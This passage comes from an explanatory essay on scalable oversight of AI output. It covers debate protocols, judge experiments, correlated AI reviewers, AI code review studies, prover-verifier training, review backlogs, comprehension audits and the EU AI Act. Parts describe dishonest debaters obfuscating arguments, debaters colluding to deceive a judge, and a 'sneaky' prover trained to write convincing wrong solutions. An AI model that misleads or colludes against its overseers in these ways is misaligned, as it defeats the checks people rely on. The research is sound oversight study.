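2. If 312 is wrong, at least one of the new numbers must be wrong too, and Bob says which.
3. Alice divides that number in the same way, and Bob again picks a half.
4. After 20 divisions they are arguing about one design, and the judge checks it.

The judge does 20 small sums and one check instead of a million checks. If Alice's count was right, Bob ends up disputing a true statement about a single design and loses.

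Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of debate with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image, chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, which made the task easier than most real arguments.

### When neither side can find the flaw

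Computer code is a more realistic case. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine that one system writes a long pull request and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the calculation step by step. The second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the pull request.

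This works because the critic knows where the flaw is. A dishonest author might break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is wrong, even if both sides know that one of them must be. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unintentionally in experiments in 2020.

Another problem with the original theory was that it allowed the honest side an impossibly long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which for a large program means explaining every piece of the code.

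The 2025 proposal avoids writing everything out by changing the critic's job:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks a probability that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until a person can judge it.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If the argument is too tangled for either of them to find it, he gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

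The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose a design works only if 100 independent parts all work. If each part has a 99.9% chance of working, the design has a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the design has only a 37% chance. Bob can therefore make a good design look likely to fail by being slightly too pessimistic about every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for honest authors only when small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion, and many machine-made designs may not meet that condition. An author can sometimes meet it by providing many overlapping tests, so that no single one is decisive.

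The guarantee is a theorem about ideal players and doesn't show how trained AI systems would behave. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined this condition incorrectly. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is dated July 2026.

### Do judges choose the right side?

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and others found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. The same year, another study found smaller gains on tasks where the judge could see everything. Debate may therefore have helped mainly by giving judges information they lacked.

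In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people who started with opinions. Across several experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each making three statements of up to 100 words.

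| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one AI that defended an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but people who read a debate were still wrong in more than 40% of cases, and guessing would be wrong in half. That is too unreliable for an engineer to approve a bracket on. She would probably do better than these judges if she could check the disputed fact herself, as with the version of the code library.

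People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but people were that confident in only about 28% of judgements. Discussing the question in groups after the debate did not help.

AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

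Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the stronger side's rating is D points higher, the weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this is 1 in 11. Engels and colleagues found that the debaters' general ability made little difference to how often they fooled the judge, while more capable judges did better. They then considered a chain like the one commenters suggested to Armstrong in 2012, in which each system supervises a slightly stronger one. The chain fails if any link fails, so three links that each hold 80% of the time succeed together 51% of the time. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time over a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of links.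 The rates for their three other tests of supervision were between 9% and 14%, and all the rates were lower for stronger systems.

These figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of older models. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters' arguments may reveal information that people didn't want disclosed.

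### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

A company could have several AI reviewers read every design. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss a flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same flaws, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer is useless. In between, the share that both miss is

m² + c × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each misses and c is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 12%.

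A manager can measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same flaws by planting known flaws in a design. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted flaws, and 15 of those are the same, then together they miss 15%, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Counting how often they report the same flaw is less useful, because even independent reviewers who each catch 80% of flaws will both report 64% of them.

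Carro and colleagues found some evidence that mixing models helps. They formed panels of seven AI judges, gave some judges a false belief about the topic, and let each panel discuss the debates. In panels that mixed five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels that used only Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

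The two kinds of panel also differed in when judges gave way to the majority. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different made-up backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. The experiment measured how judges respond to each other, but two reviewers who never talk can still miss the same errors.

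This matters because reviewers often come from the same company as the author. Sumner's AI reviewers, for example, were copies of the model that wrote the code. Hiding the author's reasoning from them may have made their errors less alike, but nobody measured the effect.

### AI code reviewers at work

Programmers now use AI critics every day. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of open-source pull requests written by AI agents: those that only automatic reviewers had commented on and those that only people had commented on. No pull request in either group had a formal approval or a request for changes.

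| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only automatic reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people, and partly blame unhelpful comments. They searched for words connected with serious problems, such as crashes and security faults, in the automatic comments on the 98 pull requests that developers had closed. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments mentioned such a problem.

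The comparison can't show that the AI reviews caused the lower merge rate. People may comment mainly on changes they are interested in merging, so nobody may have wanted a change that only a machine commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues also didn't count unhelpful comments on merged pull requests, which may have had just as many. A low merge rate isn't necessarily a fault either, because a good reviewer should stop bad changes.

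They cite a larger study with a more direct measure, in which developers acted on 60% of the comments people wrote but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool.

Programmers who use AI for code review mostly like it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for review. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made them worse, and 68% said it made them faster.

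The most common use was to understand a change (79% of the users). Fewer had AI write comments and chose which ones to post (46%), or let it post them automatically (23%). So most of these developers use AI as an assistant, unlike at the company where AI review largely replaced human review.

Their complaints match the weaknesses of critics in experiments. Of those surveyed, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that they had relied on AI too much and reviewed too little themselves. One developer described comments that look sensible but are wrong, so people follow them and break working code. The harm from such a false reject goes beyond the time spent reading it.

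Developers who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suggest this may be because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. Only 9% of the developers they contacted answered the survey, and nobody counted the flaws that reviewers caught or missed.

Many teams ran several AI reviewers on one change or had one reviewer make several passes, and developers rated this among the most helpful ways to improve the comments. Some said the extra reviewers sometimes found the same issues. Respondents most often found it helpful for authors to check their own work, with or without AI, before asking a colleague to read it.

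### Do AI companies use these methods?

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there is "no documented case" of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a protocol.

The claim is too strong if an AI critic counts. Sumner works for Anthropic, and his AI reviewers checked code that Anthropic's customers now run. Bodkin and colleagues themselves describe automatic reviews as one of the safeguards in Anthropic's programming work. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says he and his colleagues have "no choice" but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another has written. He says people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

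But these arrangements are informal, and nobody has published evidence that they lead people to the right decision. The claim fits the published evidence if a protocol means something like debate, with fixed rules and a judge of measured accuracy. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest, but theirs was an experiment on mathematics problems with known answers. A company might use such a method without saying so, since AI companies keep many details of their training secret.

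Bodkin and colleagues also argue that companies will struggle with the volume of AI output long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Researchers designed debate mainly for difficult cases. A judge who needs ten minutes for each debate could settle about 12,000 a year, while AI agents open millions of pull requests every month. Irving and colleagues expected this problem in 2018 and suggested training another model to predict the judge's decisions, so that people would judge only a small share of debates.

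## Can designs be made easier to check, or produced no faster than people can understand them?

AI critics and debates are ways to check whatever designs the machine produces. A company can also have the machine produce designs that take less work to check, or slow it down until people can keep up.

### Known parts and simple connections

One way to make designs easier to check is to limit the software to parts that engineers already understand. An engineer can calculate the strength of a plain aluminium strip with one formula, while the branching brackets from NASA's software needed simulations and vibration tests. If the software could use only straight ribs from a catalogue of tested parts, an engineer would mainly have to check how it joined them.

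She would also have less to check if fewer parts could affect each other. A design with 40 parts has 780 pairs (40 × 39 / 2), and any pair could cause a problem. Suppose the machine has to group the parts into eight modules of five, and the modules may affect each other only through connections with stated limits, such as a maximum load. She would then have 80 pairs of parts to check (ten in each module) and 28 pairs of modules, or 108 in total.

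The modules may be less separate than they look on the drawing, because heat and vibration can pass between them. For example, the telescope's cooler could have made NASA's mirror bracket vibrate even if both parts were working properly.

Restrictions also exclude some of the best designs. If the lightest bracket made from standard ribs weighs 0.25 kg and the lightest of any shape weighs 0.19 kg, the bracket that is easier to check is 60 grams heavier. That extra weight may be worth accepting for one telescope but not for an aircraft with thousands of brackets.

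### Agreeing the specification first

A reviewer who has a detailed specification can check the design against it item by item, instead of working out what the design was meant to do. The specification matters more when a machine does the work. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees said that weak instructions lead to weak code, because a language model carries them out without the objections an experienced engineer would raise.

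Their August 2026 study describes teams that supervise AI in three layers:

- specifications, plans and standing instructions that the AI reads before it writes any code
- automatic rules and tests that block code that breaks them
- people, who concentrate on how the parts of the program fit together and whether others will be able to maintain it

The first two layers overlap on purpose, so that if an AI ignores a written instruction, an automatic rule will still catch the result. If reviewers keep making the same comment, the team can turn it into a rule and stop checking for that problem by hand.

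Stolze and Strässle call these "patterns rather than recommendations", and the evidence for them is thin. Five people described their own work, and nobody measured whether the layers let fewer faults through. In a related survey of 50 developers, 13 used files of standing instructions and six used a fixed sequence from requirements to design to tasks. One interviewee warned that his team's methods depended on modern, consistent code and would probably not work on an old system.

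### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

In 2012 Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded for explaining its plans would learn to influence its readers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to prevent this by training the reader too. They used school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right.
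2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in its sneaky role it tried to write wrong ones that the verifier would accept.
3. They trained a new verifier on solutions that included the latest ones, and repeated the process.

Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem. The helpful prover's reward was

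V if the solution was right and V was above zero

−V if the solution was wrong and V was above zero

−1 otherwise

A convincing solution therefore earned a reward only if it was right. For the sneaky prover, the first two rules were reversed.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness. They judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, although it now solved many more problems.

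But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness: about 60% compared with about 80%, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*.

A loss that large can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose reviewers accept 80% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones when the solutions are hard to follow, and 90% and 20% when they are easy to follow. For 100 problems, the results would be:

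| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% right, hard to follow | 64 | 10 | 14% |
| 60% right, easy to follow | 54 | 8 | 13% |
| 80% right, easy to follow | 72 | 4 | 5% |

Kim and Lee aimed for the bottom row by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution for the verifier while keeping the same answer. The translator loses reward for making a wrong answer convincing. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the original method. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

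It is also unclear how well people would resist a model that was trying to mislead them. One of the sneaky prover's later solutions worked out how much paint was needed for 1,150 square feet of wall, at 400 square feet a gallon. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three, and the remaining steps followed correctly from that error. In a pilot with ten people, such solutions were harder to judge when they came from later training rounds. But everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

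The method needs problems with known answers and a verifier of the right size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

An accurate model can also write reasoning that helps weaker models solve problems. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 stronger models, the more accurate ones tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). The most accurate model ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking's reasoning was also among the longest, which would be a drawback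 for a human reader.

### Forty designs a week and time to check 25

Even designs that are easy to check can arrive too fast. Suppose a machine delivers 40 designs a week and five reviewers together can check 25. The queue grows by 15 a week, so 150 designs are waiting after ten weeks. A design that arrives then waits six weeks (150 / 25), and one that arrives after a year waits about 31 weeks.

The company can limit production, hire reviewers, check less carefully or give risky designs more time. To compare these options, suppose each reviewer works 40 hours a week, which allows eight hours per design. Of the 40 designs, ten are high-risk and 30 are routine. On average, 2.5 of the high-risk designs and 1.5 of the routine ones have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 80% of these flaws when they spend eight hours on a design, 60% when they spend five and 50% when they spend four.

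| Response | Designs reviewed a week | Flawed designs approved a week | High-risk designs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit production to 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hire three more reviewers | 40 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spend five hours on every design | 40 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Spend eight hours on high-risk designs and four on routine ones | 40 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Limiting production to 25 designs a week would not reduce the number reviewed, because the reviewers clear only 25 a week. The machine could use the spare time to prepare better evidence for each design. The 150 designs already waiting would remain, though, and clearing them in ten weeks would mean cutting production to ten a week.

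Hiring more reviewers works until the machine gets faster. At 80 designs a week, the company would need 16 reviewers, and experienced ones may be hard to find. Compared with limiting production, lowering the standard for every design increases output by 60% but more than triples the number of flawed designs approved.

Ranking designs by risk lets through no more high-risk flaws than hiring three people does, and adds nothing to the wage bill. It works only if the ranking is right, since a dangerous design labelled "routine" gets half the attention. The company must also accept a lighter check for routine designs. If reviewers still spend eight hours on each design, 15 a week will never be checked. The company should then discard those openly, because otherwise someone under pressure may eventually approve them all unread.

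### Trials that people can reverse

A trial can sometimes replace part of a review. Suppose a company with 100,000 users gives a new program to 1% of them, then to 10%, then to everyone, and goes back to the old version if something breaks. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that it affects someone in the first group. It will almost certainly affect someone in the second group, but only about ten people, compared with about 100 if everyone had received the program at once.

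Testing a design in a trial works if the fault shows up quickly, someone notices it, the harm stays within the trial and the company can undo it. A short trial of thalidomide would not have revealed its long-term effects. An engineered microbe might spread beyond the people who agreed to test it. If a website leaks passwords, restoring the old version won't make them secret again. In these cases, people need to review the design before anyone uses it.

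Engineers can make some changes easier to reverse. If a program moves customers' addresses to a new database and deletes the old database, reinstalling the old program won't bring the addresses back. If the company keeps both databases up to date for a month, it can switch back to the old one during that time, but it has to pay to run both.

Dividing a large plan into stages doesn't make it reversible. In the plans Armstrong imagined, each step looked harmless, so people might notice the problem only when it was too late to go back.

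### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to pause when people no longer understand what they are building. Their comprehension audits examine a "contribution", meaning a piece of research that changes a company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new way of training a model. A single contribution may include many pull requests, or the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once. An audit would work like this:

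1. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal work choose a contribution because it is important or new, because of warning signs, or at random.
2. They study it without telling the people responsible.
3. They call those people to a meeting at short notice. It might last 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. People can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.
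4. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. They then give it a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the company pauses development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that people have filled the gap.

The audits require three depths of understanding:

| Depth | Subjects |
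|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of AI models, where people need to know only as much as the rest of the industry |

At least one person has to be able to answer for each important aspect of a design, but different people can answer for different aspects. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that if an expert on an important system leaves, the team should have about two months to learn what that person knew about it.

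Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding setup. At $100 an hour, that is about $5,200 an audit. Studying to pass the audits would probably take more time than the audits themselves. If 200 researchers each spent four more hours a week studying their own projects, that would take 40,000 hours a year, compared with about 5,200 hours for 100 audits.

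People might cheat by studying the work just before the meeting or memorising an AI's explanation. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors also look for records showing that somebody understood the work when it was approved. Individuals would have less reason to cheat because they wouldn't be punished for failing, but their company would still have a reason because a failure could delay a product. Auditors who depend on the company for income or access may also be too lenient, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company can't choose.

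Passing an audit doesn't show that a design is sound. A programmer could explain every line of a program that finds the midpoint of two numbers and still not notice that their sum may be too large for the computer. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and their rules for grading findings and analysis don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding. In one of their fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline still passes because it understands what it left out.

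The audits could still reduce errors indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. People who understand a design are also better able to repair it when it fails.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require a weaker kind of understanding. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, an industrial company's guide to complying with the law, lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

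- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware that people tend to rely on its output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to make human oversight possible "as appropriate and proportionate". The EU AI Act is stricter about some uses. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that two people should verify a biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

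Article 14 requires people to understand the system, but not necessarily every design it produces. An overseer might know that a program underestimates stress at sharp corners without being able to explain why it chose a particular bracket. The law also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how regulators could test whether oversight is effective.

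These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of such products.

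### Is human understanding worth the delay?

Some people think AI research should go ahead without human checking. Bodkin and colleagues mention a research agenda that aims to automate AI research with no human inspection, and a start-up, Recursive, that relies on automated review. The people behind both acknowledge that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

There is a reasonable case for relying on designs that people don't understand, provided there is good evidence that they work. People already benefit from many things they can't explain. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it works, and patients cared about whether it helped them and what harm it did. A machine-checked proof or a good independent test can be better evidence that a design works than an engineer's explanation, since people who understand a design can still be wrong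 about it.

Waiting for people to understand everything also means giving up useful designs. Using an unread design is worthwhile on average if

v > p × L

where v is the value of using it, p is the chance of a serious flaw and L is the loss that the flaw would cause. Suppose each of the 15 designs a week that reviewers can't reach is worth $20,000, and one in ten has a serious flaw. If a flaw costs $50,000, leaving all 15 unused costs the company $225,000 a week. If a flaw costs $500,000, using them unread would lose $450,000 a week. The two choices are equally good when a flaw costs $200,000.

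The case for accepting designs that nobody has read is strongest when the designs are cheap, reversible and reliably tested. It is much weaker for research on powerful AI, where the loss could be enormous and nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. Unread work can also cause problems later. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

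They would drop the requirement for human oversight if a company made a strong safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its automated research was safe without that oversight. Until then, they think the company should have to wait.
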